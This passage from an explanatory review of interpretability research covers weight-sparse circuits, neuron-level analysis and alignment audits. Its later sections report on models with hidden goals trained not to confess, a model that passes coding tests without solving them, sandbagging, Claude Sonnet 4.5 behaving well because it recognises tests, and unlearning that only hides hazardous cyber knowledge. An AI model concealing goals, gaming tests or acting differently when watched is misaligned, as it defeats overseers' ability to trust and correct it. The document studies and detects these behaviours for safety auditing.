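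Other methods also encourage each feature to interact with only a few others. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao argues that setting weights to zero is a very straightforward way to ensure this and to avoid "interference weights", which are unwanted connections between unrelated features.

### Pruning the model to a circuit

The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. Their circuits are much finer-grained than those made of whole attention heads. Each node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one residual channel that a layer reads or writes, and each edge is a single nonzero weight.

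To find a circuit, they gave every node an adjustable number. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, its activation stays fixed at its average over the training data. An optimiser then adjusts all these numbers together to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

The constant c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. Switching a node on or off is an abrupt change with no useful gradient, so the optimiser uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The team normally looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

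This test also removes information that the two prompts in a pair share, because the averages come from all the training data. In one task, both prompts contain the same variable name, so activation patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

Circuits in a sparse model were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a task's circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely reduced performance on that task. Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions overall. Adding more weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

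### Closing quotation marks and brackets

The simplest circuit that the team examined closes a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works as follows:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
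3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it raises the logit of the matching mark.

The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could find this circuit without starting from a particular task.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Unclosed brackets in a comment before the list caused the opposite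 error.

These results are better evidence of faithfulness than the pruning score, because the circuit predicted failures of the unpruned model on new inputs. However, the team chose its three detailed examples because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The bracket circuit was also harder to isolate. Its six channels had 283 connections with the rest of the network, and the parts that the team left out of its description had another 1,217.

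### Training cost and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks but only about 60 trillion by other means. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency.

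They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small learned maps that translate activations between the two models before each attention block and each MLP. Training also includes mixed runs, in which one model computes the early layers, a bridge translates the result, and the other model computes the remaining layers. The output of these runs has to match the dense model's own output.

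In one test, the team gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they set the channel that encodes the type of quotation mark to the value it has for a single mark, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

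Both experiments used four-layer models. The results show that researchers can use a bridge to find a direction in the dense model that controls a behaviour, as a steering vector does, but they don't show that the dense model computes the quotation type in the same steps as the sparse one.

### A replication with four further tests

Jacob Drori repeated the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program and reported the results in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026). He trained three sparse models and one dense model, each with two layers, on simple stories. The main result mostly held up. All the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three language tasks, and two of them did on the third. Drori then tested whether these circuits matched the models they came from.

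Pruning can find a circuit for a behaviour that the model doesn't have. In the real task, the model completes "when rita went to the woods," with "she", or with "he" for a male name. Drori changed the target to a nonsensical one, "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that produced these words with more than 95% accuracy. The circuit's size is somewhat reassuring, since the real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

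To choose the pronoun, one head in the full model attends strongly to the name, but in the pruned model the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because it keeps only channels that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so it leaves out how the full model finds the name.

Some nodes changed roles after pruning. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned model. Another seemed to detect questions in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not show whether the sentence was a question. A researcher who labelled these nodes from the pruned model would misdescribe the full model.

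**New combinations of names.** Drori also used a simplified indirect-object task, in which the final pronoun refers to the first person named. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so two different rules would give the right answer:

| Prompt | Match the first name | Use the opposite gender to the second name |
|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him |
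| when rita went to the shop, mia urged | her | him |

Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on mixed pairs and 81% on same-gender pairs, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many of these gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender pairs, which means they were using the second rule.

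This last result is the most worrying for safety. All 77 circuits passed the test used to select them, but some behaved completely differently from others on new prompts. A good score did not identify the mechanism, as was also true of the many explanations of the XOR network.

Drori's procedure replaced the removed activations with zeros instead of the averages used in the original, because zeros usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later wrote that averages might have been more faithful, although they would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The experiments therefore don't establish how often the original procedure produces wrong circuits. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with any values they take in normal use. But they thought average values were unlikely to make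 a model look more interpretable than it is.

### How a wrong circuit can score well

Choosing which nodes to remove is a way of training a network. There are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,000, and the optimiser searches for a choice that gives the desired answers. Drori cites earlier studies in which similar searches of untrained networks, with random weights, found parts that did well on image tasks. The search must have created that ability, because the networks had learned nothing beforehand.

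One reader objected that finding a usable screw in a large enough pile of random metal would not make the shape of a real screw meaningless. That is a fair defence of studying trained networks, but it doesn't help researchers tell from a good score alone whether the model uses a mechanism or the search assembled it.

A reply to Drori's post describes how removing many nodes at once can hide errors. Suppose removing node A lowers the logit difference by 4, while removing node B raises it by 4. If the search removes both, the effects cancel and the circuit appears complete without them, even though both matter to the model. With thousands of nodes to choose from, the search can find combinations of errors that produce almost any answer.

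Layer normalisation makes this easier. Transformers divide the residual stream by a measure of its size before each layer reads it and before computing the logits. Suppose the full model's stream has a size of 10 and a component of 2 in the direction of the right answer. After division, the signal for that answer is 0.2. A pruned circuit might write only 0.5 in that direction, a quarter as much, but if its whole stream has a size of 1, its signal after division is 0.5, making it more confident than the full model.

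Drori removed this advantage by making the pruned model divide by the full model's values. In the example, the circuit's signal would fall to 0.05. With this change, circuits had to be much larger to reach a given loss. On same-gender names, the new circuits generalised better in the larger of two sparse models but worse in the smaller one, so normalisation explains only part of the problem.

### Random and adversarial ablation

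The reply proposes that researchers still choose which nodes to keep, but vary the ablation of the others instead of turning them all off at once. Stochastic ablation turns each of the other nodes down by a random amount. In adversarial ablation, an optimiser searches for the combination that does the most damage. In the example with A and B, it would remove A and leave B on, which would lower the logit difference by 4, so a circuit would have to include both nodes to pass.

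This resembles the worst-case assumption in compact proofs but is less strict, because the optimiser can use only the activations the model produces and their replacement values, and it may miss the worst combination.

The technique comes from parameter decomposition, which splits a trained model's weights into simple pieces instead of splitting its activations into features. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum:

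W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece c reads one direction, v_c, and writes one direction, u_c, while Δ is whatever the pieces don't capture. Training favours sets of pieces in which only a few are necessary for any given token. Switching off or turning down any combination of the others, even one chosen by an adversary, should barely change the model's output. Decomposing a dense model with four layers and 67 million parameters yielded about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average token used 205.

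They then looked for the pieces that make the model continue "The princess lost" with "her". The full model gives this word a probability of 0.586. A search that simply removed all the unneeded pieces kept only six, and those six gave "her" a probability of 0.895. The table shows what happened when an adversary chose which of the other pieces to remove:

| Ablation used in the search | Pieces kept | Probability of "her" against an adversary |
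|---|---|---|
| All other pieces removed | 6 | Below 0.0005 |
| Stochastic | 14 | Below 0.0005 |
| Stochastic and adversarial | 150 | 0.443 |

The six pieces matched the two strongest pathways in the larger circuit, one carrying the gender of "princess" and one linking the verb "lost" to a pronoun. They were therefore a useful outline of how the model promotes "her", but they left out the parts that suppress other words. Stochastic ablation did no better in this example, so random sampling may miss the damaging combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by switching nodes off.

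Bushnaq and colleagues' own decomposition is not fully robust either. Its predictions differed from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320 steps. But full robustness may be the wrong goal, because a strong enough adversary can break even a faithful circuit by combining tiny, normally irrelevant signals. One safeguard is to make the adversary choose a single combination for a whole batch of prompts, so that it can't exploit the noise in each one. Bushnaq and colleagues have no settled rule for how strong the adversary should be, but they suggest that an explanation should at least hold under the changes that researchers plan to make.

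The researchers also edited the model by hand, changing the output of one piece so that every emoticon would become a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning of a small add-on with 947 examples had the same effect and disturbed other text less. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning disturbed unrelated text more than the hand edit did. Editing a known piece may therefore be most useful when examples are scarce, although the researchers picked this behaviour because few pieces seemed responsible for it.

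### Reading sparse weights without pruning

Drori blames the pruning method for the unfaithful circuits and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests sparse models without choosing a task or pruning anything. It switches off one MLP weight at a time and records which predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

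To check a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed only if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to cover no more than half of the text, and its average score had to hold up over ten new samples.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
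| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to interpret, and this evidence doesn't depend on pruning. But most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable rule. The rules also describe when a weight matters rather than what it computes, and nearly all refer only to the current word and its neighbours. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave larger sparse models to future work. Their test also doesn't settle whether sparse models would still have much smaller circuits if the search used adversarial ablation. Drori recommends making this comparison with a more faithful pruning method.

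### Prospects for larger models

Sparse models have stayed small. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still called it challenging to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Gao says it is unlikely that anyone will train frontier models this way. The goal is instead a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Such a model could show researchers what to look for in more capable systems. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) cautions that the early findings don't guarantee that the approach will extend that far.

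The circuits would also have to cover much more complicated behaviour. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to the announcement on the Alignment Forum, asked how the method would scale to a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and think people may need automated tools to read them.

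Some researchers are trying to make existing models sparser so that they don't have to train sparse ones from scratch. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses additional training to make each token attend to fewer others. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) proposes a sparse decomposition of a model's weights to extract circuits efficiently. With either approach, researchers still have to show that any circuit they extract matches the original model.

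For safety work, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on an important behaviour, such as refusal or deception, which would need less compute than explaining everything a frontier model does. But the training prompts would have to be varied, or a circuit could pass the test by relying on a shortcut, as many of Drori's circuits did by using the wrong name.

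## Circuits built from a model's own neurons

Researchers who build circuits from features have to train a new dictionary for each model, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Weight-sparse models don't need a dictionary, but they take far more compute to train than ordinary models. If researchers could read a model's own neurons, they would need neither a dictionary nor a weight-sparse model. They could start tracing circuits as soon as they had the model's weights, and the circuits would have no error nodes, which stand in for what a dictionary misses.

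Most researchers had given up on neurons as units of analysis because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Since late 2025, several groups have argued that researchers gave up on neurons too early.

### What a neuron reads and writes

Many recent language models use gated MLPs. If x is the residual stream when it enters the MLP (after rescaling), neuron i computes its activation as

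a_i = SiLU(g_i · x) × (u_i · x)

The MLP then adds the sum of a_i w_i over all its neurons to the stream. The model learns the vectors g_i, u_i and w_i during training. SiLU is near zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones, so the first factor of a_i works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor can be positive or negative.

A neuron therefore either adds or subtracts its output vector w_i, and it may do each in quite different texts. Suppose w_i raises the logit of "John" by 0.5 per unit of activation. Then an activation of 4 raises that logit by 2, and one of −4 lowers it by 2. Some researchers count the two signs, or poles, of each neuron separately.

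### Neuron circuits as small as feature circuits

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at the research lab Transluce built neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement, the task Marks and colleagues had used for feature circuits. They estimated how much each neuron affected the model's choice between a singular and a plural verb, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and set the others to their average activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 460,000 neurons, keeping roughly 200 was enough for near-perfect faithfulness. When they instead ablated the circuit and left the other neurons unchanged, the model's preference for the correct verb almost disappeared.

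Earlier comparisons had treated each number in an MLP's output vector as a neuron, but these numbers are already mixtures of the MLP's activations. Circuits made from them were about 100 times larger than circuits made from the activations themselves, so some of the advantage that Marks and colleagues found for features may have come from this choice of units. Even when activations were the units, neuron circuits found with integrated gradients were somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, the gradient method that did well on the MIB benchmark. Tests on Gemma 2 9B, the largest model they used, supported the same conclusions.

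The 200 neurons don't fully explain the behaviour. The count excludes the attention heads, which kept running throughout, and RelP freezes the attention patterns, as attribution graphs do. The connections were also far less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the team needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness, too many for anyone to read.

The researchers also repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The search kept 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with features in Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron usually changed the top answer from the capital to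 the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

Finding the same steps in a different model, with different units, is good evidence for the two-step explanation. But the researchers knew which groups to look for and chose the strength of each intervention, and changing the group for "state" did not alter the top answer.

### How many neurons have one main job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles do a single main job, though many also do minor, closely related ones. He estimates that about 7% do two related jobs and that nobody can yet explain 2% to 4%. By contrast, the median neuron in Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

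Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, attributes the change to better tools and newer model designs. He also thinks he and other researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, which came from the image classifier InceptionV1. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. He now says no later neuron uses that combination. When he retrained the network with design improvements but the same size and data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

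He explains most of the remaining mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to a wider range of text during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think they were unrelated.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely, looking only at strong activations, and judged that about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He says he found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and left the details to a companion paper.

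*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. The researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the selected experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and how later components use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

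The team also tested whether written descriptions of neurons were accurate:

- A language model given only a description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, they recovered 73% of the damage that this method could repair.
- Text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

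The first test is fairly easy because random text seldom has much to do with a neuron's subject. The second is harder because the description must predict activations accurately enough to restore the model's performance. But the second test covers only strong activations, where descriptions work best. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

This study traces small circuits around individual neurons. It supports the claim that neurons are usable parts, but it doesn't show how thousands of them combine to produce a behaviour such as refusal or deception.

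### Judging neurons by their output

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, looks at how a neuron affects the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron raises the probability of "John". The automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name.

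To read a neuron's output, they use the J-lens, an Anthropic tool that translates a vector into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. They answer three common objections to studying neurons:

- **Unrelated concepts.** A neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- **Changes between layers.** When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs mostly kept their meaning.
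- **Scattered facts.** A fact usually depends on many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to it.

The third result comes closest to a circuit because it concerns the group of neurons that together recall a fact. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, says that removing a fact took 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. After the researchers intervened on the neurons for the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered "Borges" instead of "García Márquez", apparently because the remaining neurons still pointed to a famous Latin American writer.

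A neuron with a readable output may still respond to more than one subject. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the "John" neuron was active would flag Bible questions as well as password cracking, and a developer who deleted the neuron to remove hacking knowledge could impair the model on both subjects.

### Detection, steering and audits

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons in several safety applications on open models. These applications used neurons individually or in groups and did not need a full circuit.

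A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons whose activity should indicate harmful text, based on the passages that activate each neuron, its automated description and its J-lens reading. This required no labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer with good labels should still train a classifier, but neurons could help when a new kind of harm appears and labels are scarce.

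Neurons did better at steering, where adding their output vectors to the residual stream changed the model's behaviour about as effectively as trained steering methods.

The researchers also compared finetuned models with the originals, neuron by neuron, to look for hidden behaviours. Finetuning seemed to reuse neurons in the roles they had acquired during the original training, so an unusual change in a known neuron could suggest what the new training had taught. 凤凰网 describes a blind test with 68 finetuned models, of which 58 had a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean controls. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools:

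| Tools available to the auditor | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the main directions of change from finetuning | 61% |
| Both of these, and neuron readings | 75% |

One model would talk about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. The audit prompts never mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the model's outputs, but the auditor with access to neuron readings identified it in all three attempts.

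Steering along the directions of change, which doesn't require reading neurons, produced 21 of the 35 percentage points of improvement. The neuron readings added the other 14. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the answers using descriptions of how each model had been trained, which nobody would have in a real audit.

### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Shone and Dunlap's most important result for safety is about unlearning. They examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget the material in WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Some of these models chose the right letter only about 25% of the time, no better than guessing.

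The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

They found two main ways this happens. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test seemed to work like a backdoor that disrupts the model's internal calculations when triggered by cybersecurity text. Other methods, including gradient ascent and TAR, suppressed the answer near the output after the model had apparently worked it out in the middle layers. These methods strengthened some neurons that are active on all kinds of text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50.

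Two experiments tested these explanations. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning brought back some of the suppressed answers. In models trained with the methods K-FADE and CUT, the team instead removed the single direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations. The right answer then ranked first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%.

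The second experiment is more convincing because removing a direction gives the model no new information about cybersecurity, whereas restoring neurons could put back part of the missing knowledge itself. The result supports Nanda's view that current unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge. It also shows that partial understanding can be useful in practice, because the researchers found the weakness without tracing a complete circuit for any of the facts. However, the first warning came from scoring the answers differently, which doesn't require looking inside the model.

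### Objections and replies

Cammarata's essay attracted wide attention. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work while the company was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, quotes other researchers who were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Nanda found the essay interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

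Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. This narrows the disagreement considerably. Even if 90% of neurons have one main job, researchers could know what each of those jobs is and still understand very little of what a model does with the neurons.

There is a theoretical argument that neurons are cleaner than researchers expected. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that models probably compress many features into the residual stream, where space is limited, but not into MLP neurons. Superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than the compression saved. Linsefors also notes that Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition had fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there were neurons,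 though that evidence comes from a model with only 67 million parameters.

A neuron's effect may also depend on how strongly it activates and which other neurons are active. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that made a model do four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but together steered towards an unrelated one. If neurons' output vectors behave like this, a label that fits a neuron at one activation strength may be wrong at another. Hewitt deliberately trained these vectors to have several effects, so they show that such behaviour is possible, not that it is usual for neurons.

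Ablating many neurons at once can also let errors cancel, which Bushnaq and colleagues suspect happens in much circuit research. Arora and colleagues test the remaining neurons by leaving them on and ablating the circuit, but this doesn't rule out cancellation, because two neurons outside the circuit with opposite effects cancel in that test too.

The steering experiments partly address this concern, because they change small groups of neurons while the rest of the model runs normally. They show that those neurons affect the output, but not that the circuit includes everything important. Cancelling errors are also less likely to explain the small rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues measured, because they would have to cancel across a wide range of text. An adversarial ablation of the 200-neuron circuit would be a better test, though it might show that a much larger circuit is needed,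 as it did for Bushnaq and colleagues.

### Larger models use more neurons

Goodfire tested only one model when it measured how few activations a model needs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many neurons had to stay on per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

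Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose about 20-fold. The same pattern appeared in all four families of dense models:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
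| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also left out a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons in the same model, while ranking all the neurons together requires keeping 12% to stay within the same loss limit. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sent similar tokens to the same experts. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90% of neurons have one main function.

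These counts cover everything the model needs to predict a token, including grammar and formatting, so a circuit for one behaviour can be much smaller. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, but that task only requires choosing between two verb forms. Nobody has shown that a few hundred neurons are enough for a complex safety behaviour in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

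Using a model's own neurons removes one of the main burdens of working at frontier scale, because researchers don't have to train a dictionary of features first. They would still have to describe the neurons. Llama 3.1 405B has about 6.7 million of them (126 layers of 53,248), compared with 30 million features in Haiku's largest dictionary. If finetuning generally reuses existing neurons, researchers could also keep many of the descriptions when a developer updates the model.

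## Safety audits of Claude models

In an alignment audit, investigators look for goals and habits that a model's developers did not intend. Shone and Dunlap's blind test with neuron readings was a practice audit on open models, and Anthropic now audits new Claude models before releasing them. Audits test whether internal methods are useful in practice, because the auditors don't know the answer beforehand and could question the model or search its training data instead. In the published Claude audits, steering vectors and tools that describe activations in words have contributed most, though a circuit helped to settle one question about Claude Opus 4.6.

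### The blind auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks, who had earlier led the work on sparse feature circuits, and others at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden goal. They used the Claude variant that Lindsey's team also traced with attribution graphs. This model had learned from invented research about 52 supposed biases of reward models, and it secretly exploited them. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal or how Anthropic had trained it.

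The three teams that found the goal could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team could only send it prompts. The techniques that worked included SAE features, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the goal, none of which requires a circuit.

The winning teams had both the weights and the data, so the game could not show which mattered more. The data included the invented research documents, which revealed most of the answer to anyone who found them.

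Anthropic later repeated the game with automated auditors, which can play it many times without remembering the solution. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, which may have inflated the results.

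The SAE helped the agents only if its training data included the invented documents. With an SAE trained on other text, the agents failed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) worry in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the SAE may have mainly been a complicated way to search for incriminating data. Such a search would be much less useful for finding a goal that didn't come from a particular set of documents.

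### Internal tools compared with plain questioning

Testing on a single model can't establish which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half the models on example conversations showing the behaviour and half on documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess its behaviour, using one of two methods.

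An automated auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses. An audit counted as correct if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

None of the tools traced a circuit, but five were white-box, meaning they read or changed the model's activations. Two of these used steering vectors, one to make the model more honest and one to make it more likely to confess. The other three were SAE features, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens translates middle-layer activations into likely next words, and activation oracles are language models trained to describe activations.

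The black-box tools only changed how the auditor prompted the model. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues from there. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. Each tool had one version in which the auditor wrote the inputs itself and another in which a second language model generated a varied set.

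| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated inputs | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without generated inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The white-box tools helped most on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, the tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than conversation alone.

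Over all 56 models, these gains and losses nearly cancel. Much of the reason is honesty steering, which often made models admit to faults they didn't have and sent the auditor after false leads. Going by the reported figures, the other four white-box tools beat plain conversation by about 3 points on average, a much smaller gain than the best black-box tools achieved.

An internal tool could make a large difference in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Using conversation alone, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 audits. SAE features related to AI governance prompted the auditor to ask about regulation, which raised the number to 8. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

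The auditor also missed evidence in the tools' output. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor might make better use of such clues, so these results partly reflect the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5. The audited models are also artificial. They were narrowly finetuned, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually during ordinary training.

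Questioning a model also has limits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. In Shone and Dunlap's audits, neuron readings added to what outputs and steering revealed. No published benchmark seems to have given auditors circuits as a tool, so how circuits would compare with the other tools is unknown.

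### Steering against evaluation awareness

Questioning a model is less reliable if the model behaves well because it suspects a test. This happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0%, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was Anthropic's first to include mechanistic interpretability tools in its evaluations. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that represent evaluation awareness, the model's sense that someone is testing it. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes two kinds of direction: SAE features related to evaluations, which became more active during training, and steering vectors made from pairs of prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fiction and one that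 calls it real.

Subtracting a vector for evaluation awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations revealed misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 8%. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models with this awareness suppressed. SAE features did no better than the vectors, which don't require training a dictionary.

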